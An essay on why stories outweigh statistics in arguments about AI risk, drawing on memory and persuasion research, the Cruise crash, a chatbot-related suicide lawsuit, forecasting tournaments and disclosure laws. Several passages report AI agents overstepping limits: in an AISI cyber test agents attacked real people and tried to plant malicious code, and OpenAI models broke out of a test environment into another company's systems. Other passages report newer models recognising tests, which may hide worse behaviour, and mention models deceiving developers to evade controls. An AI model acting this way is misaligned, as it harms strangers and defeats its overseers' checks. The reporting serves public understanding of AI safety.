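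Participants did not overrate the stories at first, and the imbalance arose only because they later forgot one kind of evidence more than the other. Their immediate estimates were close to what the numbers alone justified, about 22 points for the statistics and 19 for the stories. A single review was fair evidence because the researchers had picked it at random. If a product has many reviews, the best estimate of the share that are positive comes from adding one to the number of positive reviews seen and two to the total seen. Four positive reviews out of 13 give 5/15, and none out of one gives 1/3, so Justin's complaint justifies the same estimate as the figure of 4 in 13.

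Graeber and colleagues explain the gap by similarity and interference. A cue, such as a product's name, brings to mind memories that resemble it, but similar memories interfere with one another. Shares of good reviews are much alike, so a person trying to recall a restaurant's figure may recall a different product's figure, or nothing. Justin's visit is easier to retrieve because few other memories involve stale fish.

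Further experiments supported this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. Asking people to imagine a typical review to go with a statistic did not increase the statistic's effect at first, but it did the next day. In a summary republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the three economists point out that stories also lose their advantage when people hear many similar ones. People may therefore forget the hundredth report of a chatbot inventing a legal case as easily as they forget a percentage.

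### Stories that survive a correction

A story can also affect people after they learn it is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had rated an invented company positively, again starting from 50%. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism. They knew the recommendation had a 50% chance of being about a different company, and the researchers then told them whether it was.

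Anyone who learned that the recommendation was about another company should have returned their estimate to 50%. On average, estimates stayed 1.3 points away in the direction of the recommendation after a bare recommendation, and 4.2 points away after a story. The extra effect persisted when participants knew from the start that the story was irrelevant, but it disappeared when the story was neutral in tone. Praise or criticism therefore seems to matter more than detail. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

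Four points out of a hundred is a small error, though the stories were short, bland and about fictional companies. The experiment also compared them with a single analyst's opinion, so it is weaker evidence about how people treat a retracted statistic based on thousands of cases.

In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. After the story had spread around the world, he said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was only a thought experiment. Some readers who saw the correction may still think AI is slightly more dangerous than they would if they had never heard the story, but nobody seems to have measured this.

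### When stories persuade more than statistics

Meta-analyses, which pool the data from many experiments, have produced conflicting results on whether stories are more persuasive than statistics. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) covered 61 papers and found that the answer depends on how emotionally involved people are. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, or when the issue involved health or affected the listener personally. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild or the issue affected other people.

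The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised both intentions and perceived risk, which is closer to a belief. The medium may matter too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies and found a small effect overall, with a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones.

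In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) pooled 14 studies that measured persuasion immediately and again up to six months later. Stories had an overall advantage of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, so the advantage hardly grew. For beliefs alone, they found no significant advantage at either time. These results are the most direct challenge to the idea that stories persuade better because people remember them.

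That does not refute the memory experiments, because the comparison messages were explanatory, such as brochures, rather than isolated figures. A good explanation also contains memorable details. The later result for beliefs was also imprecise, and was compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for stories to an advantage of a third of a standard deviation. The memory gap between stories and statistics is well supported for bare statistics, but much less certain for statistics that come with a good explanation.

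These results suggest that telling parents, on video, about a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot should be far more persuasive than showing them a table of error rates. A story about a data centre's water use in a distant country should have less of an advantage. Vividness is not always enough, since the experts in Field's survey hardly changed their opinions after reading a short warning.

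People often get an anecdote and a statistic together. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) told participants about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial who got no better. Jamie was one of the roughly 127 failures that the statistic already included, so her story added no information. It still affected whether participants thought the injections worked and whether they would try them or give them to a child.

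Anecdotes do not always have this effect. Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021), in *When and why do people act on flawed science?*, gave 87 students articles about badly designed studies of teaching methods, and adding a favourable anecdote made no significant difference. The students were more willing to adopt the method they found plausible, a tidy classroom, even though they rated the evidence for it as weaker. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Its results also suggest that an anecdote may matter less to someone who already has an opinion.

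### What people remember after conflicting figures

When two sides cite figures that seem to conflict, a listener may later forget both figures but remember a story. No experiment appears to have tested this directly, so it is an inference from the results above and from research on conflicting figures.

Figures about the same subject resemble each other, so they should be easy to confuse or forget. Smithson found that people consider sources less credible when their precise estimates conflict, and they may therefore give both figures less weight. A story still has some effect on people who have tried to set it aside, whereas a bare recommendation has almost none once they have set it aside.

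Some evidence also goes against the inference. Graeber and colleagues varied what participants learned about the other products, and stories had about the same advantage over statistics whether participants had read stories, statistics or nothing about those products. But the competing statistics were about different products and did not contradict each other. An argument over two figures might even make them more memorable. To test the effect of conflicting figures, researchers could give everyone the same story, give half of them one figure and the other half two conflicting figures, and measure their beliefs a week later.

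A story could outweigh even an undisputed statistic within a day. Suppose a person receives a reassuring statistic and an alarming story about the same product, and the two effects add up. Based on the averages from the first experiment, she would be about 2 points more reassured immediately but 7 points more alarmed the next day, without having learned anything new.

If the inference is right, a speaker with a good story can gain by casting doubt on an opponent's statistics, even without offering better ones. For example, a critic could dispute Waymo's crash rates and then describe a terrible crash, or a developer could dispute estimates of how many users a chatbot harms and then introduce a patient it helped.

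### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

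Cruise's first account to journalists left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had not shown it that part of the video either, which Cruise disputed. Lawyers hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging. They blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, not a plan to deceive. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

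The crash proves that Cruise's software could make a dangerous mistake with a person trapped under the car, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver, and one such crash in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per million miles to one per 200 million. Cruise told the federal road-safety regulator that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened every 10 million to 100 million miles before it changed the software. A single crash can't confirm or refute that estimate. The crash is even weaker evidence about Waymo, which uses different software and has a much longer record.

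Cruise's incomplete account is stronger evidence than the crash, though it is evidence of whether the company reports its failures fully. A company that does would very rarely leave out the worst part of one, so this single omission is a good reason to doubt Cruise's other statements about safety, but not those of every company that makes driverless cars.

### A death after conversations with a chatbot

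The 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI died in April 2025. According to their complaint, ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements could be true, because the conversations lasted for months.

If the complaint quotes the messages accurately and with enough context, they prove that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail badly with a vulnerable teenager. OpenAI has acknowledged that the safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The messages don't prove that the teenager would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently, and they can't show how many other users receive similar replies.

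The death would be much weaker evidence without the messages. At the worldwide suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Reporters would find it harder to identify people whom a chatbot had talked out of suicide, because those cases would not lead to an inquest or lawsuit.

### The British test incident

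In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI reported that in ten of these runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The project's developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

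The incident proves that existing models can attack strangers without permission, which refutes the claim that this happens only in fiction or simulated environments. The total number of runs is also known, and unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of them. But this is an average over several models attempting one unusual task. AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and it says the test conditions do not reflect how companies offer these models to the public. A critic would therefore be badly wrong to say that AI agents attack people 8% of the time.

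A developer would also be wrong to dismiss the result because of those conditions, since companies can run models internally without the usual filters, and someone who stole a model might remove them. People can also draw opposite lessons about oversight. AISI's security monitoring detected suspicious data leaving the system, and staff began to investigate within minutes, but by then an agent had already submitted the malicious code.

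AISI could rerun the test to learn more, which nobody can do with a death or a road accident. In October it reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person had not made attacks less common. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour might be worse when they don't suspect a test. AISI has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. A count from those records would be better evidence than the original incident of how common such behaviour is in tests.

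### A diagnosis that doctors missed

In 2023 the American television programme *Today* reported on Alex, a boy who had been in pain for three years. His mother had taken him to 17 doctors without finding the cause. She then entered his symptoms and the notes from his scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis.

This proves that a chatbot can suggest a correct diagnosis that many doctors have missed, but not that chatbots diagnose better than doctors, because a parent who got a wrong answer from ChatGPT was much less likely to appear on television. If a million people ask a chatbot about an unexplained illness, it will give 100 correct diagnoses if it is right once in 10,000 times, and 100,000 if it is right once in ten. A journalist needs only one success for a story and could find it in either case. Jacob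 Coxon's resignation was likewise evidence that one insider was alarmed, but not of how many others were.

### When one case is good evidence

One verified case refutes a claim that something never happens, and it can also reveal a fault that needs fixing. After a Cruise car dragged a person, the company recalled all 950 of its cars and changed their software without needing to know how often this would happen.

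A case is better evidence of what caused an outcome when the outcome has few possible causes. Investigators could trace the malicious code to an AI agent's actions, but a suicide usually has several causes, and a chatbot may or may not be one of them.

How much people can learn about a rate from one case depends on how many opportunities they had to find one. Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer either once in 1,000 uses or once in 100,000. The table shows how likely at least one dangerous answer is to turn up at each rate.

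| Number of uses checked | Chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 95 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% | 1 |

A tester who finds a dangerous answer within 100 tries has strong evidence for the higher rate. Someone who hears only that at least one of a million users received such an answer has learned almost nothing about which rate is right. A listener who doesn't know how many uses people checked can't tell which of these situations applies.

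The same reasoning applies to a developer who tests a model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a rate as incompatible with the results if it would have produced them less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

A system that never fails in 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 3 million failures. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, so a critic can't treat 3 million as a prediction. But a developer who says "we tested it a thousand times and it never failed" has not shown that failures will be rare among a billion uses.

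If one of the 1,000 tests had failed, the upper limit would have risen from 0.3% to only about 0.47%. The first failure changes the story from a model that has never failed to one that has, but it changes the range of plausible rates much less.

To show by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the testers would have to notice every failure. A developer who ran 3 million short conversations would still not know how the model behaves with a distressed teenager who talks to it for months.

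## What improves the argument: tested and untested remedies

Better testing would give developers and critics more facts, but they could still argue about those facts just as badly. Several remedies aim to improve the argument itself. Researchers have tried some on disputes about AI, and others only on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. A speaker who only wants to win can misuse any of these remedies.

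### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. Both sides approve the method before anyone knows the result, so neither can easily dismiss the findings because of who did the work. This should make it easier for opposing camps to accept the same evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, organised such a project on AI risk in April and May 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that could usually be answered by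 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
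| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their views.

The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain their disagreement well. Both groups thought very capable AI was coming, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

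The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, and few arguments are that strong.

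The peer-reviewed version of *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". Scholars in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs. In a survey for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said that it had changed somebody's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Some of those who called it complicated had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

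The project was more useful as a guide for listeners, who can now see that the dispute is mostly not about whether powerful AI will arrive. Koçak and colleagues argue that helping observers understand a disagreement is a different task from reconciling the people involved.

The project had only 22 participants, so it can't show what experts in general would do. One result also suggests that group membership still influenced participants, because for both groups one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may reflect sensible deference to people they respect, or loyalty. A developer or campaign group could misuse the method by choosing a weak opponent, or by agreeing only to tests that don't threaten its main claim. The second problem can arise even in good faith. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment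 from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can produce one that is peripheral to all of them.

### What the forecasts show so far

If one side had a much better forecasting record, listeners would have a reason to trust it more about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on them. The superforecasters had estimated a much lower risk of extinction. This result removes one reason to prefer their estimates, but it doesn't show that the experts' estimates were better.

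Events may be bringing experts and superforecasters closer together where argument did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. But the panel was forecasting how much AI would matter, and its members could agree on that while disagreeing about whether AI will kill anyone.

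In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* contrasted experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, with the 25% chance of human extinction it attributed to Dario Amodei. In the 2025 interview behind that figure, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The report therefore compared answers to different questions, even though it came from an institute devoted to careful forecasting.

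### Agreeing on a test in advance

Critics sometimes demand proof of safety, and developers sometimes demand proof of danger, without saying what would count as proof. Naming a test prevents this, because each side has to say what observation would change its mind, and by how much, before the result is known.

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and a developer thinks there is a 2% chance. They agree to watch whether independent evaluators find, by the end of 2028, that a model can, without human help, copy itself to another computer and avoid being shut down. Each writes down how likely they think this finding is.

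| | Critic | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before the test | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Chance of the finding if the claim is true | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chance of the finding if the claim is false | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Credence after the finding | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Credence if evaluators find nothing | 0.06 | 0.005 |

The finding would raise the developer's estimate of the risk sevenfold, and its absence would cut the critic's by three-quarters. They would disagree either way, and after a positive finding the gap would be slightly wider than before in percentage points. But listeners could see whether each had changed their estimate as promised, and a critic who stayed at 0.25 after years of clean tests would have to explain why.

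The institute's participants chose a similar question, about whether METR, which tests how well AI models act on their own, or a comparable group would find such abilities by 2030. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would be reassured if AI progressed for years without one. Although this was one of the best questions they found, the institute expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

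The researchers compared questions by calculating how much each answer would be expected to change a person's forecast. In an example accompanying the Forecasting Research Institute's data, a forecaster named Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She would still say 3% after a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people, so the cyberattack question has no value for her by this measure. Two opponents could argue about cyberattacks at length without noticing that neither would change their mind about extinction.

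Many popular arguments may do little to change minds about extinction risk because they address questions on which the disagreement depends little. Participants didn't find near-term economic effects, or progress in many AI capabilities, to be strong cruxes. In spring 2026 the institute's panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, with more than seven months to go, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both groups had probably underestimated the pace. That is a reason to expect faster progress, but sceptics who never thought extinction depended on the pace have no reason to change their minds about the risk.

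Opponents also need to agree on what a result would mean. People still disagree, for example, about the implications of tests of how well AI can do AI research. That disagreement was the starting point for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters by METR and the institute.

Vague wording lets the side that predicted wrongly dispute the result. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether one criterion required AI to break into secured private computing clusters, which would be much harder than the other criteria. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. A critic could call that a positive result, while a developer could say that nobody had shown a model copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

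The people who judge the result can also introduce errors. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel what share of panellists would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then described the answers as probabilities of those outcomes. But a panellist who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" doesn't necessarily think rapid progress has a 23% chance. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

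AI systems could soon make such forecasts much cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they handle conditional ones, such as how a particular test result should affect the risk of catastrophe. Cruxes are conditional questions, so this uncertainty applies to them. The institute's new dashboard forecasts AI catastrophes using leading AI models, which are made by companies with a stake in the answer.

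### Making companies report what they find

Agreed tests are of little use if only one side can see the results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

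The published frameworks give everyone common facts. Critics can quote a company's own promise and ask whether the company kept it, and the company can't reply that the critics invented the standard.

The incident reports do much less to inform the public argument. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Both sides will therefore know roughly how many incidents companies reported, but not enough about any one of them to judge what went wrong. However, secrecy may lead engineers to report more frankly, because they won't expect their words to appear in a headline or a lawsuit.

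The definition also leaves a lot out, because most kinds of critical incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue over whether the law required a report.

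Even when companies honestly report every incident they notice, the more careful company can look worse. If one company has ten incidents a year and notices nine, while another has forty and notices four, the first will report more than twice as many. A critic who compares the totals will blame the safer company. A developer could also improve its figures by monitoring its models less.

Outside evaluators could correct for this if they could look for incidents themselves. AISI's report on its July test was more informative than a count of incidents because it included the number of runs. But a company that chooses its evaluators can favour lenient ones, and it can steer what they study, as Meta's staff could when they told outside researchers what was possible. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluators and letting them publish without the company's approval.

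### Warning listeners about manipulation

Listeners can also learn to protect themselves through psychological inoculation, or prebunking. They see a weakened example of a misleading argument, with an explanation of the trick, before they meet the real thing. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested this with the tobacco industry's use of fake experts. People who had learned about the tactic from an old cigarette advertisement were not misled by a petition that used it to question climate change, so a lesson from one industry can carry over to another.

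The effects of inoculation are usually modest. A meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 people (Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of accurate information by 0.20. It did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share misinformation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) tested short YouTube advertisements that explained tricks such as emotional language and false choices. Among 22,632 users, usually tested within a day, those who had seen a video were about five percentage points better at recognising the trick.

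The main danger is that people become suspicious of true claims as well as false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news and found that players mostly became more likely to call any news false, without getting better at telling false from true. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants believed false claims less, but they also believed true claims less.

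The effect of a warning about misleading statements depends on how common they are. Suppose a listener hears 90 honest statements and 10 misleading ones, and believes 80% of the honest ones and 60% of the misleading ones. She judges 76 of the 100 correctly. If a warning lowers both rates by 15 points, she will judge only 64 correctly. If it lowers only her belief in the misleading ones, she will judge 77.5 correctly. With so many honest statements, a warning that lowers belief only in misleading ones can help her much less than an indiscriminate warning can hurt her.

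Either side can also use inoculation against the other. Stuckler and colleagues recommend it to health campaigners because success depends on "framing the debate first". It would also work for a developer that told people to expect "carefully chosen tragedies" just before a newspaper published a true story about its chatbot. A fairer warning would take examples from both sides and describe a habit of argument instead of naming people to distrust. It could be as simple as the instruction that helped Rogers and Norton's viewers, which was to check whether speakers were answering the question.

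### Joining a figure to a case

People remember stories better than statistics, so a communicator who has only a statistic could add a typical case to it, much as Graeber and colleagues' participants did when they imagined a typical review. Showing where a statistic comes from also helps. A narrative visualisation does this step by step in a series of pictures.

Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, tested step-by-step pictures on 1,592 Americans the day before Thanksgiving in 2020. Some people saw pictures that explained why a dinner for ten carried a 40% risk in a fictional town where 4% of people had COVID. Others saw only the final bar chart, read the story of someone who fell seriously ill after a holiday dinner, or got both. In a second study, the step-by-step pictures increased trust in the data by making people feel that they understood it. The story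 did not significantly affect their understanding.

However, a clear explanation can give people a mistaken feeling of understanding and lead them to trust a figure that isn't quite right. The 40% figure is correct only if no two infected people sit at the same table. If each of the ten guests independently has a 4% chance of being infected, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to cancel dinner.

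A designer can also choose the picture that suits an argument. Fansher and colleagues describe earlier work in which people worried less about a vaccine's rare side effects after seeing one marked dot among a million. A developer could draw the same picture of a failure that harms one user in a million, and readers might not think of the 800 people harmed among 800 million users. Fansher and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw a running total of COVID cases thought the risk was higher than people who saw new cases each day, so a critic of chatbots would likely choose the running total.

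Developers and critics need to choose their example cases by a rule that readers can check, such as drawing them at random. Even then, a single case is not enough. If 9% of a chatbot's replies to distressed users fall short, ten replies drawn at random will include no failures 39% of the time, and two hand-picked replies, one good and one bad, will suggest a failure rate of half. Printing ten random replies next to the 9% figure would give readers both memorable examples and the right proportion. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI safety.

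### On stage or on paper

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker accepts that AI has dangers but calls most extinction scenarios preposterous. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote were "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs, stir up instincts about dominance, and depend on who buys a ticket. In the only such debate he had taken part in, an opponent opened by calling his hair effeminate, and Pinker's side won. He suggested betting on predictions people can check rather than on who persuades an audience.

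On 6 October, Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that live debates were "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking". He had wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, and he would have enjoyed reading it to Pinker on stage and asking "Really?" after each sentence.

Alexander gave that wish too little credit. Lawyers make people answer for their exact words in cross-examination, and a writer can ignore an awkward question more easily than a speaker facing an opponent can. But few stage debates have a judge who can insist on an answer, and audiences often miss a smooth dodge unless they can still see the question, as they always can in a written exchange.

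Written debate also lets readers check the record. Alexander quoted Pinker's doubts about AI progress from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and pointed out that later models had overcome the failures under discussion. Pinker replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He began with a scenario that Alexander had co-written, and observed that 2027, its authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away. But the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 in the passage he had just quoted, so 2027 can't be the year its authors expected extinction. A reader can compare the two dates in a minute, whereas a live audience would probably have laughed and moved on.

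Written debate has its own weaknesses. Pinker took seven weeks to reply, and his reply takes 52 minutes to read, so many people will know it only from extracts. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a joke summary, pointed out that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This agreement is easy to miss in two such long texts. A better format might be a short list of numbered questions from each side, a word limit for each answer, and an editor who marks unanswered questions. It could also include the bets on dated predictions that Pinker recommended.

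One exchange between two practised writers can't show that writing works better than live debate in general. To find out, researchers could present the same arguments to some people as a live debate and to others as letters, then test how well each group could identify what the sides disagreed about and which questions each side had dodged.

### Does civility protect the stronger side?

Some people object that calls for a more civil argument favour whoever is already winning. A company with money, lawyers and private data can easily be patient and polite, while its critics may have only their anger to attract attention. Martin Luther King Jr.'s 1963 "Letter from Birmingham Jail" is the classic version of this complaint, criticising moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension". *The Luxury of Discussion* (Isackson, 2026), an article about a BBC debate, also raises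 the question of power in relation to AI, and its subtitle refers to "the illusion of open debate".

The objection is right about tone. OpenAI's subpoenas to small nonprofits were formal legal documents that contained no rude language, but they could have deterred people from speaking. Jacob Coxon's accusation that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" was harsh, but it led a senior colleague to confirm that staff feared for human survival. A rule against harsh language would have restrained Coxon but allowed the subpoenas. Politeness doesn't guarantee relevance either. Pinker was courteous throughout his first letter, but Alexander accused him of having spread claims that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally. Pinker disputed this account of his work. If the accusation is fair, those claims were ad hominem attacks, however politely they were phrased.

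These remedies require people to answer the question, say what would change their minds, and show the evidence, but they don't require anyone to be nice. An angry critic who names a test and accepts its result helps listeners more than a polite spokesman who avoids a test. The remedies demand more of the stronger side because it usually has more to disclose.

Anger can also work against the people who express it. In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues showed 1,183 Americans a neutral article about a new technology, nanosilver, followed by either civil or insulting comments. The insults didn't change the average view of the risk, but they widened the gap between people who already supported nanotechnology and people who didn't. A critic who wants to rouse supporters may find that acceptable, but one who hopes to persuade doubters should save harsh words for claims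 that the evidence supports, and so should a developer.
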